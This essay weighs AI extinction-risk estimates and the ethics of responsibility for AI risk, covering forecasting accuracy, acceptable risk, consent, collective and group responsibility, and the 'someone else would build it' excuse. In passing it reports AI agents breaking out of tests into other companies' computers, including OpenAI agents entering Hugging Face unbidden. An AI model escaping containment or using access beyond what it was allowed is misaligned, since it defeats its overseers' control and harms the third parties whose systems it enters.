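In 2023 the company leaders Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Others in the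 field are far more confident in either direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

We can learn a lot from these numbers about the people who give them, though perhaps little about AI. Even if Amodei's estimate is badly wrong, it shows that he had the risk in mind when he decided what to build, so he could not later say that nobody saw it coming. LeCun could say that he considered the danger and dismissed it, and the argument would then be about whether he had good reason to.

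### How good the forecasts have been

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

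Todd's own forecasts were wrong too. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

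Other checks have found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Only the forecast for a test of hacking skills was badly wrong, with progress 20 percentage points ahead of it. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who correctly predicted better models have not shown that they can predict how AI will change the world. Forecasters have no track record on AI disasters, because no such disaster has happened.

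Todd's comparison weakens the excuse that AI progressed faster than expected. Governments that put off safety rules because powerful AI seemed decades away were relying on the kind of forecast that has been least accurate. Company leaders were nearly right about the speed of progress, so they can't easily claim that it caught them unprepared.

### Whether uncertainty is an excuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of extinction risk turn vague fears into numbers that look scientific. An insurer can count past car crashes and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but nobody has a validated method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence. Shendruk (2026),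 in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise complains that Hubinger's 10% estimate makes him sound as though he knows something others don't.

Breaking the question into parts makes people state their assumptions, but the answer still depends almost entirely on what they assume. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity could survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, governments ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is doomed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, regardless of whether the others fail, the chance of doom is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of failing, it is 0.01%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 66%.

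An estimate can also be widely repeated without new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models to estimate this risk. Their median answer was exactly 10%, and they disagreed far less than human experts do. The models have probably learned from published surveys, so their agreement doesn't independently support the estimate.

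All this is a good reason not to base policy on the difference between 5% and 15%, but not a good reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a developer who releases a dangerous system also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is small, and imposes the risk on people who reasonably reject that belief. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Drug companies already have to do something similar.

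When a danger is uncertain, how much precaution people should take depends on what they would have to give up. It seems hard to excuse a company that refuses outside testing because the danger is unproven, since testing is a small burden and one of the few ways to find out whether the danger is real. A permanent worldwide ban would give up far more, so its supporters need stronger evidence than a survey. The comparison with aliens fails in one respect, because AI agents have already broken out of tests and into other companies' computers, which is evidence for at least one step toward losing control.

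### The taxi and the bridge

Even if researchers agreed on a probability, people would still disagree about how much risk a company may impose. Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. You would refuse to accept a 1% chance of everyone in the car dying to save five minutes.

Häggström then compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman could not know the probability of disaster. The possible benefits and harms were also far greater, since GPT-5 might help many millions of people but a rogue AI might kill eight billion. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

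The comparison is weakest on probability. A 1% chance of death is far too high a risk to take to save five minutes, but critics of Häggström can deny that the risk from GPT-5 was anywhere near 1%. OpenAI released the model the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and it did not destroy the world. That doesn't settle whether the release was reckless, just as arriving safely would not vindicate the taxi driver. The outcome is weak evidence that the risk was small, since a model with even a 10% chance of causing disaster would usually cause none.

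No activity is completely safe, so there must be some probability of catastrophe that people may accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the probability a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He has put his own at 2%, because many other things could wipe out humanity and AI might save us from them. If humanity has a 6% chance of destroying itself by other means this century, and AI would cut this to 2%, then building AI that carries a 2% risk of its own would lower the total to about 4%.

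Aaronson's argument compares building AI now with never building it. If waiting ten years instead reduced the risk from AI to 0.5%, the total risk would be about 3%, including about 0.6% from other dangers during the wait and the rest from dangers later in the century. His argument could therefore support a delay, depending on how much safer AI would become.

Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is well below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. Many people who advise governments seem to be near the highest risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead in AI.

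A risk limit that looks tolerable for one release can allow a high total risk over many releases. If each release has a probability *p* of causing catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Risk per release | 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
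| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not by the 35th release. If companies together released one such model a month, that would take less than three years. To keep the total risk across 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can produce trustworthy systems, 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one. Safe releases would also be some evidence that the next similar one will be safe. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so its risk could be higher. In any case, a company that considers only its own next model will miss most of the total risk. The whole industry needs a limit, which no single company can set.

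### Consent and the cost of waiting

People may take risks that endanger only themselves, but most of the people put at risk by the gamble with AI never agreed to it, and this seems to be the worst thing about it. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent. Häggström considers extending that rule to AI and finds that it doesn't work, because if everyone on Earth had a veto, somebody would use it. The same rule would have forbidden railways, power stations and most other large projects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

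Häggström proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI is a central issue that voters understand. This would be an improvement, but the leading companies are American, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia.

Hansson has suggested elsewhere that people may impose a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of those exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. This standard doesn't require anyone's explicit consent. At present, a farmer who never uses AI bears as much of the extinction risk as a shareholder in an AI company. AI companies could meet the standard more easily if they shared the benefits widely and let outsiders limit the risks.

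Supporters of faster development reply that if AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

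So the reply is a strong objection to delays that achieve little, but a weak one if an extra year of research would remove even one percentage point of risk. It gets stronger as a delay goes on, because researchers will probably learn less from each further year. Many moral theories also distinguish between killing people and failing to save them. On such theories, a company that waits withholds a benefit, while a company that rushes exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would count the deaths equally.

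### People not yet born

Most inhabitants of a very long dystopia would be people who don't exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a puzzle about whether anyone can wrong such people. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major change in technology affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, a careless AI policy would produce an entirely different population from a careful one.

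Suppose we choose the careless policy, and people in 2200 have no freedom but still find their lives worth living. One of them, Ana, complains that we ruined her life. We could answer that under the careful policy she would never have existed. She is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so we don't seem to have harmed her, and we could say the same to everybody else alive in 2200. The careless policy appears to have no victims, yet choosing it still seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

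Parfit answered that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. This handles Ana's case as long as the two populations are the same size. If they aren't, we also need to weigh the number of lives against their quality. Simply adding up well-being implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

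Other philosophers try to show that Ana is a victim. Elizabeth Harman argues that we can harm people by causing them to be in a bad state, such as pain, even if they would otherwise not have existed. But all parents create children who will suffer at some point, so Harman has to explain why ordinary births are permissible. James Woodward appeals to rights. If Ana has a right to be free, people wrong her by knowingly creating a world in which nobody can respect that right, even if she is glad to be alive. Critics reply that she might willingly give up the right in exchange for existing. She might, but we can't ask her, and she could be glad to be alive without agreeing to live under a dictator. David Boonin is one of the few philosophers who accept the conclusion that such choices are not wrong.

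Woodward's answer fits an AI dystopia well, because lack of freedom is part of what makes a society dystopian. The problem would not arise if life in the dystopia were not worth living, because Ana could then complain of having been brought into existence. It also does not affect anyone already alive, and a child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. Häggström, who fears that AI could kill everyone by 2030, calls arguments about distant generations an impractical detour. Those arguments matter more for a dystopia than for extinction, because a regime that lasted five centuries would mostly oppress people who would not have existed without it.

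## Whether a group can be responsible

People who write about AI often say that "we" are building it and will have only ourselves to blame. Persson and Hedlund called their paper *The future of AI in our hands*. Claims that humanity is responsible can simply mean that human beings, not nature, will have caused whatever happens. They can also mean that every person alive shares the blame, or that humanity itself is to blame, as a company may be after an oil spill. Or they may be a call for people to act together, without blaming anyone. To judge whether humanity itself could be to blame, it helps to know how any group can be. Philosophers have worked this out mostly for companies and states.

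### How a company can be an agent

The philosopher Peter French distinguished organisations from mere collections of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), French thought an organisation could be to blame because it has procedures for choosing what to do, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members, and roles that give people defined powers. Courtenage (2023) explains in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that French located a company's agency in its organisation chart and its policies on how to make decisions. On this view, a company acts when its board approves a plan through these procedures, but not when one of its engineers hacks a rival on a whim.

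List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on a book he wrote with another philosopher, Philip Pettit. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and that acts on those goals based on its beliefs. Even a thermostat can meet this definition. List argues that to be responsible, an agent also needs the knowledge and control that responsibility requires of people, and must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on that judgement.

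A frontier AI company seems to be a group that can be responsible. It publishes rules about which risks it will not take, employs people to test its models, and can act on what they find. OpenAI acted on such findings when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026.

But an organisation chart doesn't always show who has control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

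List also argues that group agents are real, not just a figure of speech. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as agents pursuing profit, and some international relations scholars treat states similarly. List says that if our best explanations can't do without such agents, we have some reason to believe they exist. The game theorists who model the AI race also treat companies and countries as single players, but they may do so only to keep the mathematics simple. To explain why Altman returned, a historian would have to look at what particular directors, employees and investors wanted.

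### Three directors and a release

A better reason to believe in group agents comes from how groups reach decisions. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model if its staff have tested it properly and misuse is unlikely, and otherwise to hold it back. Its three directors disagree about the facts.

| | Properly tested? | Misuse unlikely? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
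| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Most directors think the testing was adequate, and most think misuse is unlikely, yet most oppose the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which goes back to a 1986 article on courts by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

The board could vote directly on the release and turn it down. Its official views would then be inconsistent, since it would accept both conditions, hold that they are sufficient, and still refuse. It could not give a regulator a coherent explanation. Alternatively, the board could vote on each condition and let those results determine the decision. This would keep its views consistent, but it would release a model that most of its directors want to hold back.

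No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. As List explains, a group that wants consistent views on connected questions sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. If each director had an even chance of accepting each condition, independently of everything else, the majority's views would be inconsistent about 9% of the time.

The board could even release a model that no director thinks it should release. Suppose the policy also requires that the model be safe from theft, and each director doubts a different condition. Two of the three directors still accept each condition, so the board will approve the release if it votes on the conditions separately. List describes a court of three judges who reach a verdict this way, though each disagrees with it.

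The decision to release belongs to the group in the sense that nobody could work it out from the directors' opinions about releasing the model without also knowing the board's procedure. But this doesn't make the directors innocent. They adopted the procedure, they could see where it was leading, and any of them could have asked the others to think again. If misuse turns out to have been likely, Asha and Carla misjudged it, and others can ask whether they were careless. The dilemma is therefore good evidence that a board's decision depends on more than its directors' opinions, but weaker evidence that a company can be guilty when everyone in it is blameless.

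### Whether collective blame falls on the innocent

In 1948, when many people were asking whether all Germans were guilty of Nazi crimes, the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous". He argued that only individuals can be guilty, and only of conduct they themselves thought wrong. Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, agrees that only individuals bear responsibility, and holds that any moral claim about a group must reduce to claims about particular people. If a group were responsible for a crime but none of its members were, he argues, there would be no just way to divide the punishment among them.

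French replied that blame for an organisation does not automatically pass to its members. Blaming an AI company for a disaster does not show that its receptionist is to blame, nor does it clear its chief executive. List thinks individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation badly. So Lewis was attacking the practice of blaming people merely for belonging to a group, and one can believe that a group can be guilty without defending that practice.

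The objection is harder to answer for punishment. If a court fines an AI company, the shareholders lose money, the staff may lose their jobs and customers may pay more, even if none of them did anything wrong. One reply is that being harmed by a fine is different from being blamed, and that shareholders knew they could lose what they invested. This is less convincing for staff and customers. List suggests restricting what a guilty company may do, either instead of fining it or as well. For example, a court could forbid an AI company from training larger models for two years. This would be more closely related to the offence than a fine, though innocent employees would still suffer.

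List thinks that organisations have no conscious experience, and so have rights only where those rights serve people. On his view, a government that closed down a dangerous company would have to consider its workers, owners and customers, but it could not wrong the company itself. Some philosophers conclude from this lack of consciousness that a company is not the kind of thing that can be held accountable. A company certainly can't feel remorse, so blame can change what it does only by affecting the people who run it.

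Narveson thinks members share less in a group's guilt the less freely they joined and the less free they are to leave. Engineers at a frontier AI company chose to work there, and most could find other jobs. Most citizens were born into their country, and many can't easily leave it. People have no choice at all about belonging to humanity.

### The problem of many hands

The Therac-25 accidents showed how hard it can be to blame any one person when many contributed to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in government in 1980. He thought it too simple to blame either whoever is in charge or everyone involved. The person in charge may have had no way of knowing what was going on, and blaming everyone treats officials who objected to a policy like those who pushed it through. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether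 they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Sometimes particular people are at fault but outsiders can't find out who. Good records and whistleblower protections can help. In other cases, investigators may know exactly what everyone did and still find that nobody did anything bad enough to match the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as this kind of mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear.

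List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officers assumed he had closed them. The company's managers had dismissed requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. An official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. But under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a senior individual was also guilty, and the trial collapsed in 1990. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that a court can convict an organisation because of how its senior managers ran it.

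List warns against inferring that a group is guilty merely because we want somebody to blame. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre in a way nobody could have foreseen, and a stampede injures some of them, there may be no one to blame, just as no one is to blame for an earthquake. The ferry company was different because it had managers who could have considered the danger and chosen to fit the lights.

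He also suggests that governments could prevent such gaps by requiring powerful organisations to show, before they operate where the stakes are high, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. An AI company might have to name the person who decides on each release and the person who must pass on the testers' doubts. A company that left these duties vague could lose its licence before anything went wrong. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* supports this approach, tracing responsibility gaps to fragmented institutions in which engineers, executives, regulators and users all contribute without clear lines of accountability.

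Isaac Taylor, a philosopher at Stockholm University, is more pessimistic. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he considers high-stakes decisions that people leave to an AI system, where it may be impossible to hold any individual responsible for the result. He argues that it helps little to hold a group responsible instead, as some philosophers hope to do. Either the existing theories of collective responsibility don't fit such cases, or the responsibility they provide is not enough to remove the drawbacks of having nobody to blame.

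Wood (2024) replies that, at least for autonomous weapons, one or more people are almost always clearly responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI creates no new kind of responsibility gap, because every case involves either many hands or a group agent.

Taylor's first finding applies poorly to decisions about building AI. People make those decisions, often through the procedures French had in mind, such as a board approving a budget or a minister signing a contract. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to, but OpenAI had decided to test their hacking skills and had chosen how securely to confine them.

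The second finding applies better here. People who suffer a wrong usually want an explanation, an apology, compensation, and assurance that it won't happen again. After a lasting dystopia, there might be no court able to demand any of these from the company that caused it. Holding a company responsible would therefore do the most good before then, while a government can still withdraw the company's licence.

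Taylor's pessimism fits best where institutions gradually stop needing people. Thousands of companies might each hand a little more work to AI without any board or minister deciding on the overall result. Each company would be responsible for its own choices, but if anyone is to blame for the overall result, it must be a group with no shared way of making decisions.

### When strangers ought to organise

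In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible. She imagined passengers in a subway car who watch one man beat another to death. None of them could stop the attacker alone, but two or three together could, without serious injury. Held thought the passengers would be to blame if any reasonable person could see what they needed to do and that it would very probably work.

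When it isn't obvious what to do, the strangers would first have to agree on a plan. Held argued that they could then be to blame for failing to form a group that could decide. She also thought that this blame, unlike a company's, falls on each member, because a random collection is nothing more than the people in it.

Whether a group is responsible depends largely on what is obvious to its members. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) used Held's argument to blame passengers on a train who had reportedly done nothing while a man attacked a woman. The local prosecutor disputed those reports, pointing out that passengers had got on and off at every stop and might not have realised what was happening.

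It is also unclear who has the duty. *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher, 2014) describes a 2011 crash that left a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. A few passers-by failed to lift the car, but eventually eight people managed it and saved his life. No one person could have lifted it, so by the principle that "ought" implies "can", no one person had a duty to. Perhaps each had only a duty to help, by calling others over or pushing. But then, if they had all walked past, nobody would have failed in a duty to save him.

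Schwenkenbecher thinks the passers-by had a joint duty to lift the car because they could do it jointly, and that each had a duty to do their part. If people don't yet know whether they can succeed together, she thinks they should start by finding out. To act jointly, people must share a goal, and each must believe that the others will do their part. She concludes that strangers rarely have joint duties.

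Stephanie Collins argues that when a task needs an organisation, each person's duty is to take steps towards forming one, which can then take on the task. On Gunnar Björnsson's account, roughly, people share an obligation to prevent a harm that they would prevent if each of them cared about it as much as they should. If the harm happens because they didn't care enough, they share the blame, even though they never formed a group agent.

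### Developers, citizens and humanity

These accounts differ, but they all make a group's duty depend on what its members know and can do together.

| | Frontier developers | Citizens of one democracy | All of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know about the danger? | Yes | Some do | Many don't |
| Can they make a plan together? | Yes, within antitrust law | Through parties and elections | Hardly |
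| Is it obvious what to do? | Partly | No | No |
| Would their acting together be enough? | For a time | Only if other countries followed | Yes |

The developers most resemble Held's passengers. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in 2023. That year their companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on AI safety, which gave them a way to talk to one another. They had at least a duty to find out whether they could slow down together. Their leaders did not publicly back a common slowdown until September 2026. Antitrust law limits what they may agree to among themselves, but it doesn't stop them from jointly asking for a law.

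A joint duty to keep AI safe permanently is harder to establish. Each company would need to believe that the others would do their part, as players must to reach the better outcome in an assurance game. Even if the leading companies all slowed down, others could eventually catch up. Together, the leaders can gain time, so "ought implies can" supports at most a duty to do that.

A state is an organised group, so the United States could be to blame for a reckless AI policy without every American sharing the blame. American citizens have no procedure for acting as one except through the state. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, so Held's argument for blaming people who fail to act doesn't apply to them. Collins's duty applies better, because voters can support a party or campaign that wants a capable regulator, even if they don't know what the regulator should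 decide. People in a dictatorship have much less of a duty because they might go to prison for organising, whereas Held's passengers were to blame partly because they could have stepped in safely.

Humanity is the only group that could certainly stop dangerous AI, because nobody would be left outside it to carry on. But it could do so only in the sense that some combination of actions would work if everybody happened to perform them. In that sense, humanity could also end all war within a week. If "can" requires more than this, humanity can't yet stop dangerous AI, because eight billion people have no means of making a joint plan, and many have never heard that there is a danger. Humanity also isn't an agent like a company, since it has no procedure for forming a judgement and acting on it.

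The philosopher Karl Jaspers would still have blamed people individually. After the Second World War, he argued that human solidarity makes each of us share the guilt for injustices that we know about and don't do all we can to prevent. Hannah Arendt replied that where all are guilty, nobody is. By Jaspers's standard, almost everyone who has read about the dangers of AI is guilty, so the standard doesn't help us decide what to do about an executive who ignored them.

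Humanity might be responsible only in the sense that it caused the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* gives the example of an AI system that picks up a bias from the English language, and asks whether the whole community of English speakers, past and present, is responsible. Generations of speakers helped cause the bias, but hardly any could have foreseen or prevented its effect on AI.

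It makes more sense to read "humanity is responsible" as a claim about what people should do next. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) adopts the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that all human beings share responsibility for noticing problems, discussing them in public and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. They can set up institutions to do this, as the European Union has done with its AI Office. This duty doesn't require humanity to be an agent, and it leaves companies and states with their own responsibilities. Buddeberg notes that each person's share of the duty depends on their power to act. A head of government, who could invite other leaders to talks, has a larger share than a farmer with no vote and no internet connection, who can do almost nothing to fulfil it.

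## Responsibility for a harm that would happen anyway

A researcher at a frontier AI company can do far more about AI than a farmer with no vote, but may still say, "If I don't build it, someone else will." Companies say the same about their rivals. Even if they are right, that doesn't obviously excuse them.

### To hasten or to wait

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can only choose whether to speed up full automation or let others begin it. If full automation will come anyway, refusing to help cannot prevent it, but its inevitability gives nobody a reason to help. Their reason to help comes from a separate claim, that automation will be so good that people should have it sooner. Someone who agrees that it is inevitable but expects a dystopia has just as much reason to delay it.

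Drago named this outlook "technocalvinism" after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He objects that it lets people speed up a harmful technology and think themselves blameless. He also says that people who really believe their cause is inevitable don't need to work for it, yet Calvin kept preaching and Mechanize is hiring. This second objection is a little unfair, because Mechanize can believe automation is inevitable and still recruit engineers to make it come sooner. But it can't then say that their work makes no difference. If hastening automation makes enough difference to justify a career, the people who do it deserve blame if automation goes badly.

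### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who use it may mean that their contribution is too small to matter, or that the same thing would happen without them.

Glover challenged the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter by imagining a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which is as bad as stealing a whole lunch. He was more sympathetic to the claim that somebody else would do the harm anyway, though he thought people who rely on it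 often forget side effects such as the example they set.

Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

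This principle applies well to the thousands of people already working on frontier AI, none of whom could stop the work by leaving. It applies less well to the engineer and the replacement, because the torturers all press their buttons, while the replacement has not done anything yet.

### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that such acts do make a difference, at least on average. He considers a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering. In general, a 1 in *N* chance of triggering a harm of size *N* has an expected harm of 1.

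Kagan thought the torturers' case must work this way too. He argued that if the victims start out comfortable and end in agony, some press of a button must make them feel worse. Julia Nefsky replied later that year that he hadn't shown this. "Worse" may have no sharp boundary, she said, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. In that case, no torturer's press triggers the change from not feeling worse to feeling worse.

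Kagan's calculation also assumes that people have no idea how near the threshold is. Suppose a company would stop a dangerous project if at least 500 of its 1,000 researchers resigned. One researcher's resignation is decisive only if exactly 499 of the others resign. If each of the others independently has a 50% chance of resigning, the chance that exactly 499 do is about 1 in 40, much higher than 1 in 1,000. If each has a 40% chance, it is less than one in ten billion. Someone who knows that few colleagues are thinking of leaving can't use Kagan's argument to show that leaving would stop the project.

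Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepted that some people are not at fault for a harm they contribute to. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagined driving a car that uses a lot of fuel on a sunny Sunday just for fun. That one drive would not make climate change worse, and he could find no defensible moral principle that made it wrong. He thought governments have a duty to deal with climate change, and citizens should press them to do so.

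A person who pays for a chatbot is in much the same position as the Sunday driver. A researcher at a frontier company is in a different position, because the work is aimed at making AI more capable and the field is small enough that one person's effect, even if slight, is not lost among billions of others.

### Taking part

Thousands of Allied airmen bombed Dresden in February 1945, and the firestorm would have been about as deadly without any one of them. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that each airman is accountable for what they did together because each intentionally took part, regardless of how much difference each one made.

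On this view, an engineer who knowingly helps a company take an unreasonable risk shares responsibility for it, even if someone else would have taken the job. But the principle doesn't determine how much blame each participant deserves, and AI companies don't aim at disaster as the airmen aimed at a city, so their staff can be complicit only in running the risk. It is also unclear what to say about safety researchers. They join the project to make it less dangerous, but they still take part in it, and their good intentions don't settle whether they should have.

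### Blame for what nobody could prevent

In Frankfurt's example, Jones seems blameworthy for what he does for his own reasons, even though Black would otherwise have made him do it. An engineer has less of an excuse than Jones, because nobody would force the engineer to build anything. Only the outcome would happen anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether people can be blamed for such outcomes. Van Inwagen argues that nobody is responsible for a state of affairs they could not have prevented.

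John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza disagree, and in *Responsibility and Inevitability* (1991) they compare two cases. In one, Elizabeth freely launches a missile at Washington, but if she hadn't, another woman would have. In the other, Joan deflects a missile that is already on its way. She can change which part of the city it hits, but she can't stop it from hitting the city. Washington gets bombed in both cases whatever the woman does, yet only Elizabeth seems responsible for the bombing.

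Their explanation is that we should look at what actually led to the outcome and ignore backups that played no part in it. If we ignore the other woman, Washington would have been safe had Elizabeth done nothing. Joan's case is different because the missile that makes the bombing inevitable is already in the air.

This distinction separates two versions of the excuse that people often treat as one. The engineer can't escape blame by pointing to a replacement whom nobody has hired, because that replacement is like the other woman in Elizabeth's case. A rival company that is already building the same dangerous system is more like the missile in the air. If the rival would certainly finish it, a company that builds its own may not be responsible for the existence of such a system. The company could still be responsible for making the system arrive a year earlier, or for making it worse. It also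 can't use the excuse if its rivals are racing only because it is.

A person can be to blame for helping to cause a harm that would have happened anyway. But when someone is deciding what to do, it matters a great deal what their choice would change.

### Ten days a year or eight

Suppose each year of a researcher's work brings powerful AI 10 days closer, and a year of a replacement's work would bring it 8 days closer. The researcher contributes 10 days a year, but the counterfactual difference is only 2 days.

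A two-day delay may still matter. If a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, a two-day delay would save about 440,000 of the eight billion people now alive, on average. If AI would also prevent a tenth of all deaths, the same delay would lead to about 33,000 deaths. These inputs are guesses, but a tiny share of an enormous harm can be larger than the effect of anything else the researcher ever does.

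The difference also depends on what happens after the researcher leaves.

| What happens | Effect of leaving on progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| The company fills the job at once | 2 days slower |
| The job stays empty for six months | 6 days slower |
| The company hires from a rival, which hires from another, until a newcomer who adds 3 days joins the field | 7 days slower, across the industry |
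| The replacement is keener, and adds 12 days | 2 days faster |
| The company fills the job at once, but the researcher had a 5% chance of persuading it to delay by 60 days | 1 day faster |

If people contribute the same wherever they work, the moves in the middle of the chain of hires cancel out. The industry loses the researcher's 10 days and gains only the newcomer's 3. The industry may therefore struggle to replace someone whom a single company could replace easily.

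Talented AI researchers do seem scarce. Drago recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly added another half a billion. No company would pay that much for someone it could easily replace, unless it mainly wanted to keep them from a rival. But this scarcity may not last. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI models do more of the work every month. If a model can soon do 9.9 of every 10 days of a researcher's work, the researcher's resignation will hardly slow AI development.

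In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this judges George's choice only by its results, as if it didn't matter that he would be the one developing the weapons.

Researchers can easily use an estimate of their own influence as an excuse to stay. If a replacement is ready, a 3.3% chance each year of winning a 60-day delay is enough to offset 2 days of faster progress. If leaving would slow the industry by 7 days, the chance has to be nearly 12%. Few people can tell whether their chance is nearer 3% or 12%, and those who enjoy their jobs have a reason to guess high.

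The effect of delaying a company also depends on its rivals. If the company is delayed by two days and a rival is one day behind it, powerful AI arrives only one day later, and the rival builds it. That is worse if the rival is much less careful. But if rivals learn from the company's models, slowing the company slows them too.

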